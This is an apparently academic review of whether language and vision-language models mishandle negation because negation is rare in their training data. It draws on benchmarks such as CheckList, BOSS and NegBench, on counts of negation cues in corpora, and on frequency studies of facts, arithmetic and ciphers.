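The Transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTMs, but RoBERTa and BERT Large still had the highest accuracy with 30% of labels flipped. The ConvNet and the bag-of-words model lost far more than any Transformer. A summary table in the paper lists 80.39% for Transformers as a group at this noise level, but that is BERT Base's score alone.

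The ranking also depends on an odd measure. Mishra and colleagues divide the increase in flipped labels by the resulting loss of accuracy, then average over several noise levels. For the step from 0% to 30%, RoBERTa gets 30 / 6.2, or about 5, and the word2vec average gets 30 / 0.23, or about 130. A model whose accuracy hardly changes therefore gets a very high score, however inaccurate it is. The results still show that pretraining doesn't protect a model from bad labels, and that BERT Base is especially vulnerable.

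Wrong labels can also break the trend that effective robustness relies on. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data contain both label noise and nuisance features (ones that don't determine the correct answer), models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. It finds that shortcuts can contribute to this reversal by overshadowing the more complex features that do determine the answer. If this happened with negation, a developer who chose the model with the best ordinary test score might get the one that ignored "not" most often.

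### Question answering on new kinds of text

The 2020 benchmark could not fully separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of harder questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) came closer in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a Wikipedia passage. They hired crowdworkers to write questions in nearly the same way as the originals for new passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon product reviews, then tested over 100 existing SQuAD models on them.

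Models scored about the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones, so the rebuilding itself had changed little. On the other sources, their average F1 score (here the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100) fell by 3.8 points for the *Times*, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. Their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so harder questions can't account for most of the models' losses.

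Better models had smaller gaps in this study. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, a gap of 11.9 points, while the older model BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2, a gap of 21.0. But the trend line has a slope of about 1.36 Amazon points per SQuAD point. At that slope, BERT-Large's 15.5-point lead on SQuAD should grow to about 21 points on Amazon, and it grew to 24.6. Most of BERT-Large's apparent robustness is therefore expected of any model with its SQuAD score. In the film-review example, the slope is below one, so the expected gap widens as models improve, and the raw gap makes better models look less robust.

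Miller and colleagues also tested an explanation close to subpopulation shift. They divided the questions by type of answer, measured each model's score on each type, and recalculated its overall score using the proportions in the new test set, as in the invented negation example. The change in proportions explained only a small part of the losses. Grouping by how differently the question and the passage are worded also explained little, and grouping by the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing. None of these groupings isolates negation, so a change in its frequency could still matter. The same method would work for negation if someone labelled the questions that contain it.

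*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) widened the comparison to more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and 15 test sets besides SQuAD. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend regardless of architecture. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, size had no strong relation to effective robustness. This supports the 2020 finding about size with a better measure, though only for models that are small by today's standards.

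Models not fine-tuned on SQuAD were well above the trend, whether their prompts included a few worked examples or only the passage and the question. The best model with worked examples did about as well on the 15 other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised their SQuAD scores and lowered their effective robustness. Part of the loss on new text therefore comes from specialising on the fine-tuning data, and a pretraining shortage cannot explain that part.

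The comparison uses SQuAD as its reference, and only the fine-tuned models were trained on it. A model that never trained on SQuAD has no special reason to do better there than on other tests, so some of its advantage comes from the choice of reference. Results on individual datasets also differ from the averages. On SearchQA, which is built from quiz-show questions and web search results, only the larger models kept an advantage without fine-tuning.

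### BOSS and harder shifts

Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier benchmarks, including the SST-2 and IMDb pair, were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, entailment, finding names in text, and question answering. Each task has one large and varied dataset for fine-tuning and three others for testing.

To choose the test sets, they used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over each dataset, and computed the cosine similarity of the averages. On a scale where identical datasets score 100, SST and IMDb score 84.6. Then they fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon reviews and preferred the datasets on which its accuracy fell most.

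| Test set | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy of T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 100 | 90.9 |
| DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 |

By this measure DynaSent is more similar to Amazon reviews than IMDb is, yet accuracy on it is 45 points lower, so topic and wording are clearly not what makes it hard. DynaSent combines sentences that were difficult for existing models with sentences people wrote to fool a model. IMDb also has no neutral reviews, which presumably makes it easier than the three-way datasets. BOSS shows that fine-tuned models can still fail badly at a familiar task, but its test sets were chosen because they produce large drops in accuracy, so its scores can't be used to estimate the drop from a typical change of source.

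Yuan and colleagues also tracked in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy while varying model size, training time, the amount of fine-tuning data and the number of adjustable parameters. For most pairs of datasets, the two accuracies followed a straight line. In question answering, out-of-distribution scores rose slowly at first, then faster. For models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, an entailment dataset written to fool models, accuracy on ANLI first fell as accuracy on MNLI rose, and only later improved, so a single straight line would give the wrong baseline for ANLI. A shortcut could produce this pattern if models learn it early and rely on it less as they improve, though the curve alone isn't enough to identify one.

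### When the pretraining data is secret

All of these tests define "in-distribution" by the fine-tuning data, but for a large commercial model, the pretraining and fine-tuning data may both be private. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its benchmarks are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

Other evaluations also assume that their test inputs are unlike the model's training data. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for large language models, includes 9,592 sentences based on SST-2, some with words swapped ("do" becomes "doth") and others paraphrased in a different style. These sentences differ from SST-2, but a large language model's pretraining data probably includes a good deal of Shakespeare. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists BOSS among benchmarks that test how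 such models handle data unlike their training data. Yet BOSS defines its sentiment shift relative to Amazon reviews, and a chat model may never have been fine-tuned on those, or may have seen all of the test sets in pretraining.

Effective robustness also becomes ambiguous when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares plots of accuracy on one new test set against two possible references, ImageNet and the photograph collection YFCC. A model trained on YFCC can look robust when ImageNet is the reference only because ImageNet was not its training distribution. Researchers could use one reference set for each training source, but they would need to know the sources.

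What these tests can measure depends on how much the developer publishes. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has published the pretraining data for its language model OLMo.

| Public data | What researchers can measure | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training stage | Differences in accuracy between test sets; changes in the answer when only one word changes | Whether a test set is new to the model, or a construction rare in its training |
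| Fine-tuning data only | Gap and effective robustness relative to fine-tuning data; the effect of more labelled cases | Whether pretraining had already supplied similar examples |
| Both stages | All of the above; how often a word, construction or test sentence occurs in pretraining; the effect of retraining on a different mixture, if they can afford it | Which occurrences taught the model something, without further experiments |

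For a closed model, the most useful test of negation is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in whether they contain the negation. If a model gives the same answer with and without an important "not", it has made a mistake, whatever its training data contained. Minimal pairs can't show whether the mistake happened because negation was rare in the training data. Investigating that requires counting negations in text that is open to inspection.

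## How often negation occurs in English and in benchmarks

Rarity can explain a model's mistakes with "not" only if some aspect of negation is rare. That could be the word itself, the negations that change the answer to a task, or particular negated statements such as "Madrid is not the capital of France". These differ enormously in frequency, and people who call negation rare often don't say which they mean.

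### Counting negation cues

A negation cue is a word or affix that negates, such as "not", "never" or "un-". The simplest way to count cues is to search text for words on a list. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) searched 89,552 customer-service tweets this way and found an explicit cue in 26% of them. But in the paper's annotated corpus, 247 of 2,921 matches (about 8%) didn't negate anything.

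In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to find negation cues. The network represents each word by its GloVe vector and part of speech, and an LSTM processes the sentence in both directions. A final layer then labels each word as a standalone cue ("never"), a word with a negative prefix ("inconsistent"), a word with a negative suffix ("emotionless"), or not a cue.

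The detector was trained on Conan Doyle stories in which other researchers had marked the negation cues. On test sentences from the same collection, 92.75% of the cues it flagged were real, and it found 92.05% of the real ones. Hossain and colleagues then ran it on over 13 million sentences.

| Text | Sentences | Share with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations | 510,458 | 29.92% |
| Film reviews | 616,287 | 28.97% |
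| Books | 1,809,184 | 28.45% |
| Spoken conversations | 538,973 | 27.43% |
| Book reviews | 4,845,154 | 22.64% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 883,436 | 22.63% |
| OntoNotes (mixed texts) | 63,918 | 17.14% |
| Wikipedia | 2,735,930 | 8.69% |
| RTE (entailment) | 16,389 | 7.16% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 1,138,598 | 1.19% |

Negation is common in ordinary English. Wikipedia has much less of it than conversations or books, perhaps because an encyclopedia mostly states what is the case. SNLI has hardly any because its texts are captions, which describe what is in a photograph. MNLI, which draws on ten genres, has about as much negation as book reviews, so negation is not rare in all benchmarks.

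The detector was trained on Victorian and Edwardian detective stories, so most of this text was out-of-distribution, and its error rate could be higher on chat or Wikipedia than on the stories. Still, detection errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 28% versus 1%. Counts by other methods also fall within the table's range. *Using Structured Representation and Data* cites 13.8% for BioScope, a biomedical corpus, and 13.5% for a general Twitter corpus.

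### An estimate for BERT

BERT's developers disclosed what it read. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, list about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. At 20 words a sentence, that is 40 million sentences from books and 125 million from Wikipedia. Applying the shares in the table gives

40 million × 28.45% + 125 million × 8.69% ≈ 22 million

BERT's pretraining text therefore contained some 22 million negated sentences, about 13% of the total.

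This estimate assumes that negation is as common in BERT's books as in the books in the table. Hossain and colleagues counted negation in 500 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old works. BERT's books came from BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published e-books. Bandy and Vincent (2021) report in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* that about 26% of these are romances and 14% are fantasy. The share of negated sentences in BookCorpus could be higher or lower than 28.45%.

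The sentence length is also a guess. Bandy and Vincent report that BookCorpus has 74 million sentences with a mean length of 13 words, and *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) split a 2022 copy of Wikipedia into 144 million sentences. These counts raise the estimate to about 34 million. However, only 7,185 of the 11,038 books in BookCorpus are distinct, and removing the duplicates would lower the estimate to about 26 million if the duplicates are of typical length. Shorter sentences are also less likely to contain a negation. If only 15% of the sentences in BERT's books were negated, the original calculation would give about 17 million.

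None of these corrections comes close to making negation scarce. During pretraining, BERT had to predict a random 15% of the tokens in each passage, so in one pass through the text it would have had to predict the negation cue in about three million of the 22 million sentences.

Not every negated sentence teaches a model much about negation, because the model learns mainly from predictions that depend on the negation. In "She did not arrive until Friday", predicting "until" depends on the "not", since "She arrived until Friday" isn't English, but predicting "Friday" teaches the model very little about negation. The number of training predictions that depended on a negation is unknown.

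Later models were trained on far more text. The range that Chang and Bergen gave in 2023 goes up to 1.5 trillion tokens. If sentences average 25 tokens and negation is as uncommon as in Wikipedia, a corpus of that size would contain about five billion negated sentences. A shortage of "not" in the training data is therefore a poor explanation for BERT's mistakes, and a worse one for those of current models.

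### Negations that change the answer

The counts so far include unimportant negations, whose removal would leave the correct answer unchanged. Hossain and colleagues (2020) read 100 pairs with a negation from each entailment dataset. The negation was unimportant in 76% of the RTE pairs, 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MNLI pairs. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he has a shirt. The share of unimportant negations was highest in neutral pairs, in which the first text neither supports nor contradicts the second, at 93% in SNLI and 83% in MNLI.

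In 2022, Hossain and colleagues extended the analysis to eight other datasets with a more accurate detector. They read all the negated examples in each validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), except for the Quora question pairs, where they read 1,000. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on each dataset and scored it separately on important and unimportant negations, though only five datasets had both kinds.

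| Dataset and task | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant, among negated validation examples | RoBERTa on unimportant | RoBERTa on important | Important cases (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 101 |
| SST-2: film reviews | 16.0% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 97 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 26 |
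| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 10 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 20 |

The scores are correlations for STS-B and macro F1 for the rest. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The last column follows from the percentages.

A model can ignore almost every negation in QQP, STS-B and QNLI and still give the right answer. For example, one QNLI question asks when Lavoisier published his work on combustion, and the sentence paired with it describes an experiment with "no overall increase in weight". The sentence doesn't answer the question with or without the "no". In WiC and WSC, every negation could be ignored. CommonsenseQA is the exception, with slightly more negations that affect the answer than negations that don't.

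Hossain and colleagues conclude that most of these datasets have too little negation, but that depends on what the datasets are compared with. Their range for general English, 22.6% to 29.9%, leaves out Wikipedia. QNLI is made from Wikipedia passages and questions about them, and its share of 8.7% is about the same as Wikipedia's. The bigger problem with QNLI is that its negations rarely matter.

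Ordinary test scores don't show the difficulty with negation. RoBERTa scored 0.93 on SST-2 examples with a negation and 0.94 on those without, but among the negated examples it scored nine points lower when the negation was important than when it was not. On QNLI the score dropped from 0.92 to 0.67, though the lower figure comes from about 20 examples, so a single answer can change it by about five points.

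RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points when Hendrycks and colleagues moved it from SST-2 to IMDb, so important negations within SST-2 seem to reduce performance more than a change of source does. The comparison is rough because Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracy for the larger RoBERTa, while the nine-point drop on important negations is in macro F1 for the smaller one. That drop is also based on about 97 important and 166 unimportant cases. If F1 varies about as much as accuracy would, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 17 points.

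The validation examples come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so a shift between the two can't explain these errors. The errors could still reflect a lack of important negations in the fine-tuning data. Multiplying the shares in the table by the training-set sizes that Devlin and colleagues list gives roughly 35 important negations in STS-B, 430 in QNLI, 1,500 in QQP and 4,000 in SST-2. CommonsenseQA has fewer than 1,000.

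The drops are largest on STS-B and QNLI, which have the fewest important negations, and smallest on SST-2, which has the most, as the explanation predicts. But there are only five datasets, and they differ in their tasks, their scoring and how well a model would do by guessing. Sentences with an important negation may also be harder for other reasons. In a film review, for example, the rest of the sentence often suggests the opposite sentiment, as in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie".

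### Simple negations in CheckList

A researcher who reads through a validation set finds only the negations that happen to be in it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing many short tests of a single ability. A researcher writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and a program fills the slots to produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the tests from this template.

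Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services and two models fine-tuned on SST-2, BERT Base and RoBERTa Base. The table gives the percentage of tests each one failed, with an example of each test.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
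| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa seemed to handle negation well in SST-2. Ribeiro and colleagues found a negation in 18% of its validation examples, and the two models classified 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly.

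The new topic alone doesn't explain BERT's failures on sentences about airlines. These sentences are out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on film reviews, but BERT made no mistakes on the ones without a negation. The combination of a new topic and an unfamiliar sentence structure could still be the cause.

The two models also had the same fine-tuning data, yet BERT failed 84.8% of the tests with "wasn't" at the end and RoBERTa failed 7.2%. That difference must come largely from pretraining. This is some evidence that more pretraining text helps, as the rarity explanation predicts, though RoBERTa's revised training procedure may also have contributed.

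CheckList also includes tests in which a neutral sentence should stay neutral when negated, such as "This aircraft is not private." BERT and RoBERTa failed over 95% of these. But SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, and both models failed over 80% of neutral sentences even without a negation, so these failures are weak evidence that the models mishandle negation.

In the question-pair tests, RoBERTa never confused "How can I become a biased person?" with "How can I become a person who is not biased?" But it failed 88.6% of the tests in which a "not" and an antonym cancel out, as when "a positive person" is reworded as "a person who is not negative". This pattern could mean that RoBERTa had learned to treat two questions as different whenever only one contains "not". It could also mean that RoBERTa didn't know the antonyms, and it also failed every test that required matching "more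 optimistic" with "less pessimistic".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested reading comprehension in a BERT Large model fine-tuned on SQuAD. Given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", it answered "Mark". It failed every test of this form. When the negation was in the passage, as in "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is.", it failed 67.5% of the tests.

How often BERT failed on a negated passage depended heavily on the names and the occupation. When the passage stated that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, BERT chose the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the roles were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias was reversed for "secretary", where BERT wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%.

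These sentences have the same structure and the same "not", so neither the frequency of the word nor the novelty of the construction can explain the 86-point difference. The model was evidently choosing the person it associated with the job. This is the best evidence for a shortcut in these tests, although it doesn't show why the model hadn't learned to use the "not" to correct that choice.

### Rare cues and rare statements

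A model's training text can contain "not" millions of times and still rarely contain some other negation cues. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, collected Wikipedia sentences with 214 different cues. Among single-word cues, "not" was about 1,300 times as common as "forbid" (41.81% of occurrences versus 0.032%). The 167 cues with a negative affix ranged from "unable", at 10.29% of occurrences, to "uncarved", at 0.004%.

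If rare cues were the main problem, models should do well on common ones and badly on the rest. Tan and Blanco divided the questions in CondaQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark about negated passages, into four groups by how common the cue is. These are the accuracies of the models before any extra training on negation:

| Model | Most common cues | Second group | Third group | Rarest cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
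| BERT Large | 46.7 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | 55.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 48.9 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 59.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 54.6 |

The larger Llama model lost about five points between the most common and the rarest cues, and BERT Large did slightly better on the rarest. Rare cues may be a little harder, but all four models got at least 40% of the questions wrong even when the cue was among the most common. (These are small models by 2026 standards, and current commercial ones may behave differently.)

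Almost all whole negated statements, however, are rare. If there are 195 countries with one capital each, there are 195 true sentences of the form "X is the capital of Y" but nearly 38,000 of the form "X is not the capital of Y", one for every capital paired with the wrong country. People have little reason to write most of these, because they deny a statement mainly when someone might believe it. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is therefore probably far more common than "Lima is not the capital of Norway".

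None of the counts above measures this frequency. Hossain and colleagues' detector and a search for "not" would each count both sentences as negated. Most of the 38,000 sentences would also be missing from a larger corpus. But a model that had learned the 195 capitals and how "not" affects a sentence could correctly classify all of them as true or false without having been trained on any of them. Their rarity is a problem only for a model that can't get the answer right unless it was trained on the statement or something close to it.

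## Failures that follow frequency: rare facts, rare tasks and negated captions

If rarity causes a model's mistakes, the model should do better on items with more relevant training examples, and removing those examples should hurt its performance. Researchers have looked for this pattern in facts, arithmetic and word puzzles. Their results help show whether mistakes with "not" have the same cause.

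### Rare facts

Language models answer questions about famous people better than questions about obscure ones. To find out how closely this follows the training text, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took factual questions from two public collections and counted the pretraining documents relevant to each (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). A document counted as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The counting program could recognise the same person or place under different names and took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

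The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions; 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents for just one of the two names works less well. When the names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither name's count predicted accuracy.

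BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when they had about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when they had about 10,000. That is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents would add only about 3 points.

People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions probably weren't confusing or badly written. They could still differ in some other way that made them harder for the models, which had to recall the answers instead of reading them.

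To test whether the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered crawl of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of C4) and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them.

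This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which may explain part of the drop. The experiment also deleted all the relevant documents for a question, so it shows that a model needs some of them, but not that 10,000 are better than 100.

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but the improvement is slow. By extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times as many as BLOOM has. They found that putting the Wikipedia passage containing the answer in the prompt works far better. Accuracy rose sharply and became higher on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones.

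That result makes rare facts an imperfect comparison for negation. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" fails to use the "not" in the question, which is a different problem from missing a document. Arithmetic and puzzles are closer comparisons, because they also require a model to apply a rule to what is in the prompt.

### Common and uncommon numbers

A model that has learned to multiply can work out 23 times 18 without having read the answer, so its accuracy shouldn't depend much on how often 23 appears in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked GPT-J to multiply and add numbers and to convert units of time.

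They summarised the results with a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication and addition, frequency is how often the first number appears. For conversions, it is how often the number and the unit of time appear within five words of each other. The prompt contained either 2 or 16 worked examples.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap |
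|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J must have got at least 77% of products right for the most common numbers and at most 23% for the least common. More examples didn't help much. The gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, because it got 100% right. We would expect no gap from a model that has learned the rule, but any model with 100% accuracy would also show none.

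Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap, and they didn't test this by removing training data. Common numbers, such as ten, are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. GPT-J's accuracy did differ by over 20 points between 24 and 23, which are almost the same size, but that is only one pair.

Even the rarer numbers in this study occur millions of times in the Pile. Examples of multiplication with a given number are far less common than the number itself, and GPT-J presumably lacked those examples. Informative examples of "not" may be scarce in the same way, so the some 22 million negated sentences in BERT's training text don't by themselves rule out a frequency effect for negation.

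### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, called rot-1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 such ciphers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used them to compare tasks that differ in frequency but hardly in difficulty.

McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for shift ciphers and found that three were much more common than the rest: rot-1, the simplest example; rot-3, which Julius Caesar used; and rot-13, which people on internet forums use to hide text such as spoilers. They gave GPT-4 100 encoded sentences for each cipher, told it the size of the shift and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about 50% in rot-13, but less than 3% in every other shift, including 2% in rot-2.

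Difficulty can't explain why a model can shift letters by one or three places but not by two. The frequency explanation also has a problem, because GPT-4 decoded rot-13 less well than rot-1 or rot-3, even though rot-13 is by far the most common of these ciphers in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's private training data may contain a different mixture of documents from C4. Rot-13 mostly appears in forum posts, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear in explanations of how ciphers work. A model probably learns more from an explanation than from an encoded post with no translation, so counting how often each cipher appears may be the wrong measure.

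Pig Latin provides a more gradual comparison between nearly identical tasks. Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found very few mentions of each variant in the Pile: 68 for "-way", 46 for "-ay", 26 for "-yay" and 8 for "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%.

Two other pairs of tasks had larger differences. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly when using the first letters of words and 3% when using the second letters. It applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula correctly 33% of the time, but never did so for a similar formula with no everyday use.

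These experiments involved no retraining, and nobody outside OpenAI can count ciphers in GPT-4's training data. Using C4 as a substitute is reasonable, since Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking quiz questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five public datasets. It is less certain that this also holds for ciphers.

Accuracy also depends on how probable the correct answer is. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51% to 13% when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words. When it failed, it often produced fluent English with a different meaning. For example, it decoded one rot-12 sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Answering "Madrid" to a negated question could be a similar mistake.

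OpenAI later trained o1 to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that an early version scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks. It got 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. But these tasks may have been too easy for o1 to show a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the decoded sentence was improbable.

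The model generated far more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not on the other three. Extra reasoning can apparently make up for a lack of training examples, and so can better instructions. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) has a model work out a strategy for a task and turn it into a prompt, and on shift ciphers this helped most with the less common shifts. So even if a developer improves performance on a rare task without adding training data, rarity may still have been the original problem.

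### Newer models

Frequency still predicts how well models recall facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, from four families, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so extra examples make little difference when a model knows almost nothing or almost everything about a topic. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, quality was about 0.08 higher for topics with ten times as many works.

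However, S comes from a catalogue of academic publications, not the training data. A topic with more publications also gives a model more real references to choose from, which makes the task easier. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this from the effect of repeated exposure.

Counts from the actual training data give similar results. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for each person or thing. The open model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In models with public pretraining data, including OLMo 2, accuracy was higher for names that appeared more frequently. It was also often higher when the person appeared more frequently under other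 names, so a model can partly apply what it learned under a common name to a rare one.

Other researchers have built tools that link a model more directly to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds, within seconds, where parts of an OLMo model's response appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. *LUMOS* (2026) counts exact matches for names in OLMo 2's pretraining data and compares common entities with ones that appear only once. A match shows that the model could have learned something from a document, but showing that it did requires an experiment like Kandpal and colleagues' retraining.

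The frequency effect isn't universal, though. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on questions about 100 documents, then replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones. If familiarity with the names had helped, accuracy should have dropped more for documents with more common names. There was no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). The average frequency of the names in a document is a crude measure of what a model knows about it, but the result fits the earlier finding that rarity matters much less when the model can read the relevant information.

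### Negation in image captions

Because captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, models trained on them are a useful test case for rarity.

OpenAI's CLIP model has one network for images and another for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption but dissimilar for other pairs. A program can then find photographs that match a written description. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples and two main tasks, to test how CLIP and related models handle descriptions with a negation.

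In the retrieval task, a model searches for an image using a description such as "a beach with no people" and is scored on how often the right image is among the top five results. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, adding a negated statement to the description lowered the scores of CLIP and two versions trained on other data by 7 to 8 points. The drops were larger on pairs of generated images that differ only in whether they contain a particular object.

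In the multiple-choice task, a model picks the correct description of an image from four options, such as "This image includes a person but not a fork." Most of the CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's CLIP did best, with 39% on COCO, but an appendix table lists its score as 16%, so the exact figure is uncertain. On another set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right description had no negation and 3% when it was purely negative.

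A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that CLIP was following a misleading rule. If a model ignores "not", the false sentence "This image does not include a person" looks like a good match for a photograph of a person. Alhamoud and colleagues found that models often chose this kind of sentence, and that CLIP assigned nearly the same numbers to captions with and without a negation.

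Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of negation in the training captions, but they don't measure how much there was. The closest available figure comes from SNLI, where 1.19% of captions contain negation. CLIP-type models learn mostly from web captions, where the share could be different. If the share were the same in LAION-400M, the set of about 400 million captioned images used to train one of the tested models, it would still include nearly five million negated captions.

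The way CLIP is trained may also be part of the problem. It learns to match each image with its caption from among a batch of captions. It can match "a beach with no people" using only the word "beach", unless the batch also includes a crowded beach. Most negated captions would therefore teach it little about what "no" means.

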